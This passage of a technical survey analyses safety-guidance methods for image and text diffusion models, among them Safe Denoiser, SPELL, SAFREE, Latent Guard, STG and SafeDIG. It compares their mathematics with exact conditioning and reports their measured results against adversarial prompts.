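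A list of example images does not by itself define an unsafe region, because individual points have probability zero in a continuous space. A sampler conditioned to miss exactly those points would behave as before. Each method therefore needs a rule for how far an example's influence extends. Safe Denoiser, the method of Kim and colleagues, treats the examples as a random sample of all unsafe images. Shielded Diffusion forbids a ball around each example.

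### Estimating the unsafe denoiser and its weight

Safe Denoiser starts from the exact identity, in which the safe prediction equals the data denoiser $D$ plus the posterior odds times $D - D_{\text{unsafe}}$. The network supplies $D$. The negation set $z_1, \dots, z_N$ has to supply the rest. For the unsafe denoiser, the algorithm takes a weighted average of the examples:

$$\hat{D}_{\text{unsafe}}(x_t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n\,\frac{q_t(x_t \mid z_n)}{\sum_m q_t(x_t \mid z_m)}$$

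Here $q_t(x_t \mid z)$ is the Gaussian density of reaching $x_t$ by adding noise to $z$, so examples more likely to produce the current noisy state get more weight. If the examples were a random sample of the unsafe data, this average would approach the exact unsafe denoiser as $N$ grew.

The weight is harder to estimate. The posterior odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})\;p_t(x_t \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})\;p_t(x_t \mid \text{safe})}$$

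The kernel average $\beta(x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n q_t(x_t \mid z_n)$ over the negation set estimates the density in the numerator. Estimating the denominator would require the same kind of sum over every safe training image at every step, and Stable Diffusion's training set contains billions of images. Kim and colleagues drop the denominator and use $\eta\,\beta(x_t)$ as the weight, with a hand-tuned constant $\eta$, so the theorem no longer applies. They argue that the numerator alone captures the trend, because it rises as the state becomes more likely to be unsafe.

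That is not always true. In the two-point example, $+1$ is safe and $-1$ is unsafe. The negation set is the single point $-1$, and we choose $\eta$ so that the weight is exactly right at $x = -0.5$.

| Noisy value $x$ | Posterior odds | Kernel weight $\eta\beta$ | Prediction corrected with $\eta\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 13.65 | 0.47 | $-0.80$ |
| $-0.5$ | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| $+1$ | 0.034 | 0.10 | 1.14 |

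Between $-0.5$ and $-2$ the danger rises twentyfold, but the kernel weight falls because it measures how close the state is to the example at $-1$, and $-2$ is farther away than $-0.5$. The odds measure how much better the unsafe point explains the state than the safe point does, and at $-2$ the safe point explains it very badly. On the safe side, the kernel overshoots only to 1.14, compared with 2.25 for a constant weight of 0.68.

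No choice of $\eta$ fixes this, because the kernel weight is about thirty times too small at $-2$ and three times too large at $+1$. The two-dimensional experiment with half and double the exact weight showed that errors in both directions matter.

The weighted average has its own difficulty in a space with as many dimensions as that of images. Suppose a latent has 16,384 elements of variance 1, and two unrelated examples are equally far from the image being formed. At $\alpha_t = 0.2$, where 96% of the variance is noise, the noise alone gives one example more than 1,000 times the weight of the other about 85% of the time. With hundreds of examples, the average is then usually close to a single picture, whereas the true unsafe denoiser at that stage gives a blur of very many unsafe images.

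Kim and colleagues' code uses a fixed kernel width of 3.15 with SAFREE and 1.0 with Safe Latent Diffusion. The exact width is $\sigma_t$, which never exceeds 1 in Stable Diffusion. A wider kernel spreads the weight over more examples, but it is no longer the likelihood in the identity.

Two further rules limit when the correction acts. The algorithm sets the weight to zero if $\beta$ is below a threshold. The attack success rate followed a U shape as the threshold varied, so correcting only the states near the examples worked better than correcting every state. The correction for nudity also acts only at noise levels 780 to 1,000 out of 1,000, roughly the noisiest fifth of the run, because a weighted sum of example pictures disturbs the fine detail later on. An exact correction would not need a stopping time, since the odds go to zero once the image is safe.

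The correction also ignores the prompt. In the text-to-image version, the algorithm corrects the network's prediction for an empty prompt and then adds ordinary guidance toward the user's prompt. So even exact odds would be the odds that an average image is unsafe, which are low, whereas for an MMA-Diffusion prompt the probability of an unsafe image starts at about 96%.

### What Safe Denoiser achieved

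In the clearest experiment, Kim and colleagues tested Safe Denoiser combined with SAFREE on 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, using 515 nude images as the negation set. The table gives attack success rates.

| | Without SAFREE | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| Without Safe Denoiser | 96.2% | 60.1% |
| With Safe Denoiser | 63.3% | 46.9% |

SAFREE and Safe Denoiser each stop roughly a third of the failures alone, and about half together. If Safe Denoiser had removed the same proportion of failures with SAFREE as without it, only 39.5% would have remained, so the two partly prevent the same failures. The gain over Safe Latent Diffusion was larger, from 88.1% to 48.1%, which fits the idea that examples help most where a text description fails. Using the examples adds almost no time, about 0.02 seconds per image. However, NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6 both selected the 515 images and scored the results,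 so the method steers away from what this detector recognises.

For a wider range of harms, they sampled 3,000 images generated from the I2P prompts and tested on prompts from CoPro, a separate collection with the same seven categories. The average probability of inappropriate content fell from 0.223 to 0.187 without another safeguard, and from 0.153 to 0.144 when the method was added to SAFREE. With SAFREE, adding the method raised the probability for illegal activity and shocking images.

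Two experiments without text prompts come closer to testing conditioning. One used validation photographs of Chihuahuas as the negation set to stop an ImageNet model, which draws a requested class, from producing Chihuahuas. When Chihuahuas were requested, the share of images that a classifier recognised as Chihuahuas fell from 68% to zero. But recognition also fell from 76% to 14% for the other 999 classes, a result reported only in the appendix. Conditioning on "not a Chihuahua" would have left nearly all of those images unchanged.

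The other experiment used 1,000 photographs of women as the negation set for a model of human faces. The share of women fell from 64.0% to 55.6%, whereas exact conditioning would have reduced it to zero. This correction was evidently far too weak, while the ImageNet one was far too broad. Errors in both directions are to be expected when the scale of the weight is set by hand.

### A ball around each example

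Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Shielded Diffusion*, state precisely what they want to avoid. They draw a ball of radius $r$, called a shield, around each example $z_k$, and the finished image has to lie outside every shield. Their method, SPELL (sparse repellency), checks the denoiser's current prediction $D$ against the examples and adds

$$\Delta = \sum_k \max\left(0,\ \frac{r}{\|D - z_k\|} - 1\right)(D - z_k)$$

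If the radius is 60 and the prediction lies 45 from an example, the factor is one third, and the prediction moves 15 units outward, onto the surface of the ball. Beyond 60 the push is zero, so images whose predictions stay outside every shield come out unchanged. When Kirchhof and colleagues generated fourteen pictures of a dog playing with a ball, each repelled from the earlier ones, four were identical to the unguided pictures.

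SPELL checks only the average prediction, though. In the two-point example with a shield of radius 0.5 around $-1$, the prediction enters the shield only when the probability of an unsafe ending exceeds 75%, so at $x = -0.5$, where that probability is 40%, SPELL does nothing. Once the prediction is inside, SPELL moves it to $-0.5$, not to $+1$, the only safe point. A run that stays on the $-1$ side ends at $-0.5$, which is outside the shield but never occurs in the data. SPELL moves a forbidden prediction to the nearest permitted place, while conditioning would replace the forbidden images with draws from all the safe ones.

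Kirchhof and colleagues prove that finished images stay outside the shields if no two shields overlap. Where shields overlap, the pushes can cancel, and the proof does not apply. The guarantee covers where images may lie, but not how often each permitted image appears. Kim and colleagues make the same point about SPELL when they present their own method as a generalisation of it. Their identity determines the whole distribution, but their algorithm, which drops the denominator, guarantees neither where images lie nor how often each one appears. Safety-Guided Flow, a later method, recasts both methods in one framework.

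### From "outside all balls" to a sum over balls

An appendix to *Shielded Diffusion* derives a rule similar to SPELL from the h-transform. The conditioning function is the probability that the finished image lies outside every shield $B_k$, and the derivation begins with

$$\nabla \log P\left(x_0 \notin \textstyle\bigcup_k B_k \mid x_t\right) = \sum_k \nabla \log P\left(x_0 \notin B_k \mid x_t\right)$$

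A sum of logarithms corresponds to a product of probabilities, so the equation generally requires the events of avoiding each shield to be independent given the noisy state. The appendix doesn't state this assumption. Elsewhere, Kirchhof and colleagues assume that shields are disjoint, for the push and its guarantee. If the image could land in either of two disjoint shields, these events can't be independent, because an image inside one shield is certainly outside the other. For example, if the image has a 0.3 chance of landing in each, the probability of avoiding both is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, while the product is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

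The error weakens the guidance. Write $p_k$ for the probability of landing in shield $k$. For disjoint shields the exact gradient is

$$-\frac{\sum_k \nabla p_k}{1 - \sum_j p_j}$$

whereas the sum over balls divides each $\nabla p_k$ by $1 - p_k$ alone. With two shields at 0.3, the push has 57% of its proper strength. With a hundred shields at 0.009 each, it has about a tenth. When only one shield is within reach the step is exact, and when the total probability is small the error is negligible. It matters most early in sampling, when a state could still end in many different shields.

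The derivation then replaces the distribution of possible final images with a Gaussian of unit variance centered on the average prediction. In a latent of 4,096 elements, nearly all samples from such a Gaussian lie about 64 units from its center. A ball of radius 20, which the paper uses for some of its models, has practically zero probability even when it is centered on the prediction. Kirchhof and colleagues report that they struggled to tune this softer rule, partly because the push never reaches zero, and chose SPELL because it is simpler and needs less computation. SPELL pushes in the same direction as the approximate h-transform but sets the strength of the push geometrically. They acknowledge that it uses the average prediction where the h-transform requires samples of possible final images.

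### Protecting 1.2 million images

The largest experiment shielded all 1.2 million ImageNet training images with a radius of 60. Without SPELL, 7.60% of 50,000 images generated by the EDMv2 model landed inside a shield, and the paper's examples of these are near-copies of training images. Checking every shield at every step would take too long, so the sampler used an approximate search for nearby training images. The fastest search cut the share to 1.08%, and the most thorough cut it to 0.16%, or about 80 images. Precision, a measure of realism, hardly changed.

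With its most thorough search, SPELL raised the time per image from 2.43 to 13.54 seconds. Generating images without SPELL and redrawing those that fail would be faster. Since 92.4% of images already pass, this takes 1.08 runs on average, or 2.63 seconds, and needs one search per finished image instead of one at each of 50 steps. At the time per search that the paper's timings imply, the total would be just under 3 seconds, and the images would follow the correct distribution up to errors in the search. Kirchhof and colleagues reject this approach as wasteful. SPELL could be worthwhile where most images fall inside a shield, but in this experiment most did not.

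SPELL is also used to make a set of images more varied, by keeping each new image away from those already generated or forming in the same batch. This deliberately departs from the model's own distribution, because independent draws from a prompt often look alike. On captions that each match several real photographs, recall for a latent diffusion model rose from 0.236 to 0.289, and FID barely changed (9.50 to 9.55). For Stable Diffusion 3, recall rose from 0.379 to 0.483, but FID worsened from 20.1 to 35.2 and precision fell from 0.313 to 0.211. The gain in variety evidently came partly from images unlike any of the reference photographs.

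### What a finite set can represent

A negation set can be complete when the harm is copying particular images, because the operator can list them. No such list exists for a general concept such as nudity. Covering a region with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^d$ balls in $d$ dimensions, so even if only 100 of a latent's dimensions mattered, the minimum would be about $10^{30}$ balls. Examples of a general concept can therefore work only if the method generalises from them.

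How the method generalises from its examples depends on what the distance between images captures. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that images close together in the latent space share colours and composition. A shield around a nude photograph may therefore exclude a clothed person in the same pose against the same background, but admit a nude in another pose. They suggest, but did not test, measuring distance between the outputs of an image-recognition network instead. With a few hundred examples, Safe Denoiser still removed many unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion. This may be because early in sampling only the rough layout is being determined, and a few hundred images can cover the common layouts.

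### From images to text

Text diffusion models start with a passage whose tokens (words or parts of words) are all masked, and fill them in over many steps. At each position, the network gives every possible token a probability. If each token is coded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, these probabilities are the average of the possible clean texts, so the safe-denoiser identity still holds. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, from May 2026, applies the identity with a negation set of unsafe passages.

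The limits of a finite set of examples appear quickly in text. Masking hides tokens but never changes them, so an example that differs from the partly written text in one visible token has zero probability of having produced it. After a few steps, no examples are left to average. The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) therefore gives each mismatch a small score instead of zero and divides the logarithm of the total by the length of the passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a tenth of the tokens visible, an example that matches all the visible tokens then gets only three times the weight of one that matches none. The exact kernel would give the second example no weight. SAD's weight again omits the safe data, and the paper calls the method "not a safety certificate".

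On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, SAD reduced unsafe completions from 38.4% to 32.6% for the model MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% for the model LLaDA. The examples came from the same collection as the prompts, and examples from other collections gave smaller reductions. In a separate run with MDLM, the unsafe rate fell from 37.8% without SAD to 34.8% with 100 examples and 31.2% with 1,000, but rose to 32.8% with 5,000. If the method were simply a sampling estimate of the exact correction, 5,000 examples should have done at least as well as 1,000.

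Results against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat a model's safety training, depended on the attack. On LLaDA-1.5, SAD cut the success rate of the PAD attack from 43.6% to 29.0%, but cut that of the DIJA attack only from 64.3% to 62.8%. These figures come from the best setting found for each defence.

SAD's effect on refusals is the clearest evidence that it does not condition the model on safe answers. When LLaDA-Instruct received harmful requests directly, it refused 87.4% of them without SAD and 6.6% with it, while the attack success rate stayed near 4%. A refusal is a safe answer, so restricting the model to safe answers would have raised the share of refusals slightly, to about 92%. SAD replaced most refusals with other text. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged more of the new answers as unsafe. The paper attributes this mainly to their style but does not rule out real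 harm.

In October, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) extended SAD in *The Tokens Strike Back*. They state that SAD has no theoretical guarantee because its weight is approximate. Their extension, SADDER, compares the network's internal activations at each position with those for harmful and safe texts, and applies SAD's correction only where they are closer to the harmful ones. They prove that the correction at a position is exact if its strength equals the posterior odds that the position is unsafe, but the activations are only a proxy for those odds. Even with exact odds, the corrected distributions at separate positions may not be consistent with a single distribution for the whole passage.

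The table gives their results for LLaDA-Base on 600 unsafe prompts from each of two collections. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model (lower is better), and is computed here on harmless prompts.

| Method | Unsafe, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 17.5 | 38.6% | 17.5 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 30.0 | 27.1% | 47.1 |
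| SADDER | 29.4% | 18.4 | 29.9% | 27.8 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 19.5 | 18.6% | 19.5 |

SADDER damages harmless text much less than SAD does, but it is safer on only one of the two collections. The method in the last row generates eight complete answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, which is similar to redrawing until the result is safe. It was the safest method in the table on both collections and kept perplexity close to the original, but it used eight times as many network evaluations.

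## Latent Guard, SAFREE and safe text embeddings: acting on the prompt's representation

Gates, negative prompts and example images intervene while the image is being generated, but a safeguard can also act on the encoded prompt. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and the diffusion model receives the prompt only in this form. Adversarial prompts also have to pass through the encoder, even those that look like gibberish to a person or get past a word filter.

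Before sampling starts, the embeddings can be used to work out at most what share of the prompt's images will be safe, because whether a particular image is safe also depends on random noise. A safeguard that uses only the prompt can refuse the request or change it, but it cannot determine which runs of that prompt will be safe.

### Latent Guard

Some commercial image generators block prompts that contain words from a blacklist, and users get around the list by rephrasing. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, replaced word matching with a comparison in a learned space. They trained a small layer on top of the frozen text encoder. Given a listed concept $k$, such as "murder", and a prompt, such as "a man gets murdered", the layer gives most weight to the tokens related to the concept. It produces one vector $e_k$ for the concept and another, $e_{p,k}$, for the prompt as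 weighted by that concept. Training pulls the two together when the prompt contains the concept. It also pushes the concept away from harmless rewrites, such as "a man gets kissed". The system then applies one rule:

$$\text{refuse if } \cos(e_k, e_{p,k}) > 1 - \gamma \text{ for any listed } k$$

Liu and colleagues built the CoPro dataset to train and test Latent Guard. On 145 concepts that were on the test list but absent from training, Latent Guard classified 86.7% of prompts correctly when the unsafe prompts named the concept, 82.4% when they used a synonym and 81.9% when they used adversarial text. Word matching scored 89.5%, 48.2% and 49.4% on the same three tests, where guessing would score 50%. With 578 concepts, the check takes about a millisecond, and an operator can edit the list without retraining the model. But the list has to be long, since accuracy on an external dataset fell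 from 79.4% to 60.0% when the team removed half of the concepts.

A prompt that passes the filter goes to the unchanged model, so its images, including unsafe ones, follow the original distribution. Suppose users send two prompts equally often, and 10% of the first prompt's images and 60% of the second's are unsafe. Refusing the second prompt still leaves 10% of the delivered images unsafe, and it also blocks the 40% of the second prompt's images that would have been safe. Checking finished images would avoid both errors.

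The danger of a prompt also depends on the model. The MMA-Diffusion prompts produce nudity about 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *InGuard* (2026), which describes a safeguard for newer models, tested prompts from this collection on five such models, and a different detector flagged between 1.2% and 25.5% of the images as pornographic. Comparing a prompt with a list of words doesn't account for this difference, but a prompt classifier calibrated on a model's actual images could supply a starting probability suited to each prompt, which Dynamic Negative Guidance lacks.

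### How SAFREE edits a prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the prompt's embeddings instead of refusing the prompt. An operator lists unsafe keywords, whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix $C$. The matrix $P_C = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$ projects any vector onto the span of these columns.

To find the risky tokens, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time and averages the embeddings of the others. Call this average $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ when token $i$ is missing. Its distance from the unsafe subspace is

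$$r_i = \|(I - P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\|$$

If leaving out a token moves the rest of the prompt away from the subspace, that token probably contributes to the unsafe meaning. SAFREE flags the token when the distance $r_i$ exceeds the average of the other distances by more than 1%. Because the rule compares tokens within one prompt, it can miss a prompt whose unsafe meaning is spread evenly over all its words. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that implicit prompts can still get through, which fits this weakness.

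SAFREE then replaces each flagged embedding $p_i$ with

$$p_i' = P_{\text{in}}\,(I - P_C)\,p_i$$

The inner projection removes the unsafe component. The outer projection, $P_{\text{in}}$, then projects the result onto the span of the averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, so that it stays compatible with the rest of the prompt. The outer projection can partly undo the inner one. For example, if the unsafe subspace is the horizontal axis in two dimensions and the prompt's span is the diagonal, the vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$ and then $(0.5, 0.5)$, so half of the unsafe component comes back.

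The sampler uses the edited prompt only for the first $t'$ steps, rounded to a whole number, and then returns to the original:

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\left(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{proj}}$ is the prompt with every token projected. The paper calls this self-validating filtering because a prompt that the projection changes more gets more edited steps. The argument of the sigmoid lies between 0 and 2, so the formula as printed always gives a narrow range of 5 to 9 steps. If SAFREE has flagged no token, the edited and original prompts are identical and the number of steps does not matter.

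SAFREE's last component, latent re-attention, works inside the diffusion network. It computes the network's features under the original and edited prompts and splits them by spatial frequency. The low frequencies carry the overall layout, colour and style. Where a low-frequency component is larger under the edited prompt, SAFREE scales it down to avoid oversmoothed images.

Most of the protection comes from the projection. On the P4D prompts, projection alone reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 41.7%, and the complete method reduced it to 38.4%. Adding only the step limit raised the rate to 46.1% and slightly improved FID. Replacing the flagged tokens with empty ones worked about as well on P4D and better on MMA-Diffusion (51.2% against 59.7%), but FID was somewhat worse.

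### A distribution for another prompt

If the sampler used the edited prompt $c'$ throughout, the images would follow the model's distribution for $c'$. This is always a proper distribution, which negative prompting cannot guarantee, but it is the distribution for a different prompt. Suppose the original prompt gives nude figures in 60% of its images, robed figures in 30% and swimmers in 10%. Redrawing until the image is safe gives 75% robed figures and 25% swimmers. The edited prompt might give 35% robed figures, 10% swimmers, 50% landscapes and still 5% nude figures. The projection does not constrain these proportions to match the original ones.

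Switching back complicates matters. With exact scores, and $s$ as the noise level at the switch, the finished images follow

$$\int p(x_0 \mid x_s, c)\;p_s(x_s \mid c')\,dx_s$$

The edited prompt determines the image's rough layout, then the sampler switches to the original prompt to complete it. In general, the resulting distribution is not the model's distribution for any single prompt, and unsafe content can return after the switch.

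SAFREE also changes images that don't contain the concept it is asked to remove. When asked to remove Van Gogh's style, it altered pictures in the styles of four other painters by 0.31 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, compared with 0.10 for Safe Latent Diffusion. An exact correction would be close to zero for those prompts.

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, trace this problem to the geometry of the text embeddings. They collected unsafe terms in seven categories and measured how many directions carry most of the variation. One category needed about 22 directions, and all seven together about 187. A subspace fitted to six categories covered the seventh much less well than those six. Widening the subspace improves coverage but also removes harmless meanings. A linear classifier that detected 94.5% of unsafe terms also flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms and 27.0%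 of harmless terms about subjects such as combat sports and medical emergencies.

Their own method, CALM, stores matched pairs of unsafe and harmless descriptions. It does nothing unless the prompt lies closer to the unsafe side of some category. For an active category, let $q$ be the unit vector that points from harmless to unsafe, and $m$ a safety margin. When only one category is active, each token embedding $v$ becomes

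$$v' = v - \max(0,\; q^\top v + m)\,q$$

The correction is zero on the safe side and grows with the violation, which is the pattern exact conditioning requires. However, its size depends on distance in text space rather than the probability of an unsafe image, and the result is again a different prompt. CALM adds a second correction during sampling that removes the part of the guidance pointing from the harmless description toward the unsafe one.

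### Safe Text Embedding Guidance

An edit fixed in advance cannot respond to what the model is drawing. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compute the edit from the forming image. At each step, the network predicts the clean image $D(x_t, c)$, a detector gives it a safety score $g$, and the sampler follows the gradient of that score back to the embedding:

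$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g\left(D(x_t, c)\right)$$

For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores. The sampler skips the update when the prediction already looks safe enough.

An alternative is to apply the same detector to the noisy image by adding $\nabla_x \log g(D(x_t, c))$ to the score. This would be the h-transform if $g$ were proportional to the probability that an image is safe, and if applying $g$ to the average image gave the same result as averaging $g$ over the images. Detectors rarely meet the first condition, though they may still rank images correctly.

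Na and colleagues compared image-space guidance and text guidance in two dimensions. The model's distribution is a bell curve of variance 1 centered at the prompt, $c = (1, 0)$, and the probability of being safe falls with distance from $(1, 2)$. The correct conditional distribution is a bell curve of variance ½ centered at $(1, 1)$. When $g$ had the right shape, image-space guidance reached the right region. When they distorted $g$ without changing how it ranked points, image-space guidance landed farther from the correct distribution, while text guidance was less affected.

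In the same example, changing $c$ moves the bell curve but never narrows it, so no single edited prompt gives the correct distribution. The nearest one, $(1, 1)$, has the right center but twice the right variance. Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG) has an advantage over a fixed edit because its edit depends on the current state, so it can also narrow the distribution.

Their theorem concerns the effect of a small edit $\delta = \rho\,\nabla_c g_t(x, c)$, where $g_t$ is the expected safety score of the finished image. A first-order expansion gives

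$$\log p_t(x \mid c + \delta) = \log p_t(x \mid c) + \delta^\top \nabla_c \log p_t(x \mid c) + O(\rho^2)$$

Taking the gradient with respect to $x$ gives the original score plus a guidance term, which favours noisy images that become more likely as the prompt moves in the safer direction. Na and colleagues interpret the term's exponential as the probability of a safe ending, and conclude that STG preserves the model's distribution while making its images safer.

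The theorem does not support that conclusion. The supposed probability exceeds 1 whenever the two gradients in the product point the same way, and it need not equal the true $h$. The expansion also covers only one small edit, whereas the algorithm carries the edited embedding forward, so up to about 40 edits can accumulate in a run of 50 steps. In the theorem, the gradient accounts for how $\delta$ changes with $x$. The network, however, returns the score for a fixed embedding, so the sampler omits the term $(\partial\delta/\partial x)^\top \nabla_c \log p_t$, which is of the same order in $\rho$ as the term it keeps. The paper proves no bound on the distance between STG's images and the model's safe ones.

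Its practical results are much stronger than its theory. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on adversarial nudity prompts. Similarity is one minus the LPIPS distance from the unguided image.

| Method | Safe images | Similarity | Seconds per four images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – | 15.8 | 8 GB |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 76% | 0.65 | 22.7 | 14 GB |
| SAFREE | 36% | 0.73 | 23.2 | 14 GB |
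| STG, fastest setting | 79% | 0.90 | 23.9 | 45 GB |
| STG, slowest setting | 92% | 0.84 | 50.8 | 45 GB |

STG needs the memory to compute gradients through the network, and half-precision arithmetic halves the amount. NudeNet was used both to guide the images and to evaluate them, but STG kept its lead when a second detector was used for evaluation. On harmless captions, STG had an FID of 22.0, compared with 23.2 for the unguided model and 26.9 for image-space guidance. Their CLIP scores were 31.1, 32.0 and 30.0, respectively.

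STG steers away from whatever lowers the safety score, which can be computed from a text description or a detector. For violence, Na and colleagues use CLIP to measure how well the predicted image matches the words "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". CLIP encodes these words, so the guidance does not depend on how the diffusion model represents them. This matters for models already retrained to remove a concept. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that guidance based on a written concept loses its effect on such models, probably because they no longer associate the words with what the sampler should avoid. The paper proposes learning a substitute embedding from harmful images. On a model retrained against violence, STG still worked better than the other training-free methods that Na and colleagues tried.

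### Steering inside diffusion transformers

Newer image generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use diffusion transformers, in which text and image tokens pass through the same stack of layers and influence each other. The prompt's representation therefore keeps changing after the text encoder has finished. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeDIG, a method that intervenes inside the stack.

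SafeDIG uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features and then reconstructs them. Its training data are differences between the activations for a safe prompt and those for a harmful version of it. To cover a new kind of harm, Xue and colleagues keep the features and retrain only the reconstruction on a few examples. During sampling, SafeDIG either blends an activation $a$ with its reconstruction or pushes it away from $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$, the reconstruction from harmful features alone:

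$$a' = a - \gamma\,(\hat a_{\text{harm}} - a)$$

They trained on six of the seven I2P categories and used the seventh, sexual content, as the new harm. On FLUX.1 Dev, the share of images that either Q16 or NudeNet flagged fell from 24.7% to 11.5% overall, and from 16.5% to 8.0% for sexual content. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the overall share fell from 45.7% to 25.7%. SAFREE, which they adapted to both models, reduced the overall share to 36.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but raised it to 30.1% on FLUX.1. The share rose even in some categories whose keywords SAFREE had received, so editing the prompt may work on one model but not on another. Steering at a single position worked best in the middle layers, where text and image information first mix.

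SafeDIG is farther from conditioning than STG, and its paper specifies no target distribution for the images. If no harmful feature is active, $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$ is close to a constant, and the formula multiplies the activation by roughly $1 + \gamma$ instead of leaving it unchanged. A cap on the size of the intervention limits this unwanted change.

### When to refuse

Refusal is better when almost none of a prompt's images are safe. Redrawing until one is safe would take many runs, and an edited prompt would give the user a picture they did not ask for, perhaps without their knowing. Refusal is also better when the request itself is harmful. If somebody asks for a sexual image of a real person, a version in a swimsuit may still wrong that person.

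Substitution also gives a determined user more attempts. Xue and colleagues generated ten images per prompt. With SafeDIG on FLUX.1, the detectors flagged 11.5% of the images, but 38.0% of the prompts produced at least one flagged image. If failures were equally likely on every prompt, about 71% of prompts would have had at least one. The failures were instead concentrated in fewer prompts, and about 30% of the images from those prompts were flagged. Refusing those prompts would remove many failures with little effect on other users.

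A substitute makes more sense when the request has an ordinary safe reading, as with a figure study or a battle scene. *InGuard* therefore refuses prompts it grades as unsafe, edits the embeddings of risky ones and leaves harmless ones unchanged. A detector then checks every image partway through sampling and stops the run if it finds a problem. Across five recent models, this gave a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% and disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a conventional prompt filter and image filter used together.

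When the detector stops a run, the user gets no image. An operator could instead start again from fresh noise. For unedited prompts, this would be rejection sampling with an early check. The resulting images would approximately follow the model's own distribution restricted to safe images, as far as the detector can judge safety halfway through a run. Each failed attempt would use about half the computation of a full run.

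## Learned conditioning functions

Prompts, gates, example images and edited embeddings are all substitutes for $h$, the probability that a noisy state will end as a safe image. Another approach is to estimate $h$ directly and follow the gradient of its logarithm, as in the h-transform. The method that needs the least computation applies an ordinary safety classifier to the denoiser's prediction of the clean image. Other methods use more computation to train a network that predicts how runs end.

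### Scoring the predicted image

The shortcut replaces the average verdict on all the images a state could become with the verdict on their average:

$$h_t(x) = E[g(x_0) \mid x_t = x] \approx g\left(E[x_0 \mid x_t = x]\right)$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's probability that a clean image is safe. In the two-point example, the output of a classifier with a threshold at 0 does not reflect the 40% chance of an unsafe ending at $x = -0.5$. The output is also constant on each side of the threshold, so it gives no direction for the push.

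A smooth classifier provides a direction, but the strength of the push can be badly wrong. For example, $g(y) = 1/(1 + e^{-10y})$ classifies both real points with near certainty. The push in the table is the gradient of $\log g$.

| Noisy value $x$ | True chance of a safe ending | Shortcut's estimate | Exact push | Shortcut's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 35% | 5% | 1.30 | 8.67 |
| $-0.5$ | 60% | 87% | 0.81 | 1.25 |
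| $0$ | 80% | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The straight line $g(y) = (1+y)/2$ would give the exact answer in every row. Both classifiers classify $-1$ and $+1$ correctly and differ only in between, where there are no data. High accuracy on real images therefore doesn't guarantee that the shortcut works, especially early in sampling, when the prediction is a blurry image unlike any in the classifier's training set.

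Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, use the shortcut on Stable Diffusion. (SFW stands for "safe for work".) At every step their sampler decodes the predicted latent, and CLIP compares the picture with a phrase such as "violence and nudity". The cosine between the two serves as a harm score $p_h$. If it is at least 0.23, the sampler shifts the prediction $D$:

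$$D \leftarrow D - \gamma\,\nabla_D \log p_h(D)$$

with strength $\gamma = 75$. Below the threshold, sampling continues unchanged. An operator can redefine harm by writing another phrase, and the score does not depend on what the diffusion model associates with that phrase.

The threshold limits damage to harmless images, but the formula does not condition exactly. It uses a cosine where conditioning requires a probability. Even with a probability $p_h$, subtracting the gradient of $\log p_h$ would divide the density by a power of $p_h$, as negative prompting does, whereas conditioning multiplies it by $1 - p_h$. The sampler also differentiates with respect to the predicted image instead of the noisy state, which saves memory because no gradient has to pass through the diffusion network. This omits the derivative of the denoiser, which is proportional to the covariance of the images the state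 could still become and would have confined the push to directions in which the image can still change.

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues tested three versions on I2P prompts tagged as sexual, violent or harassing. They used NudeNet at a threshold of 0.2, which flags more images than the usual 0.6. They compared the versions with ESD, which retrains the model.

| Sampler | Nudity detected | Flagged by Q16 |
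|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| One phrase, "violence and nudity" | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| Four terms: violence, nudity, NSFW, harmful | 5.3% | 27.9% |
| Terms from Stable Diffusion's own filter | 6.6% | 35.9% |
| ESD | 4.0% | 26.3% |

All three versions reduced nudity, but the version that used the filter's terms, which concern only sexual content, increased inappropriate images overall. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suspect that lower image quality made some pictures more disturbing. With the four terms, a predicted aesthetic score fell from 5.09 to 4.69 on the I2P prompts but only from 5.08 to 5.00 on harmless captions, so quality dropped mostly in images that the method had reason to correct.

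### Learning $h$ from the model's own runs

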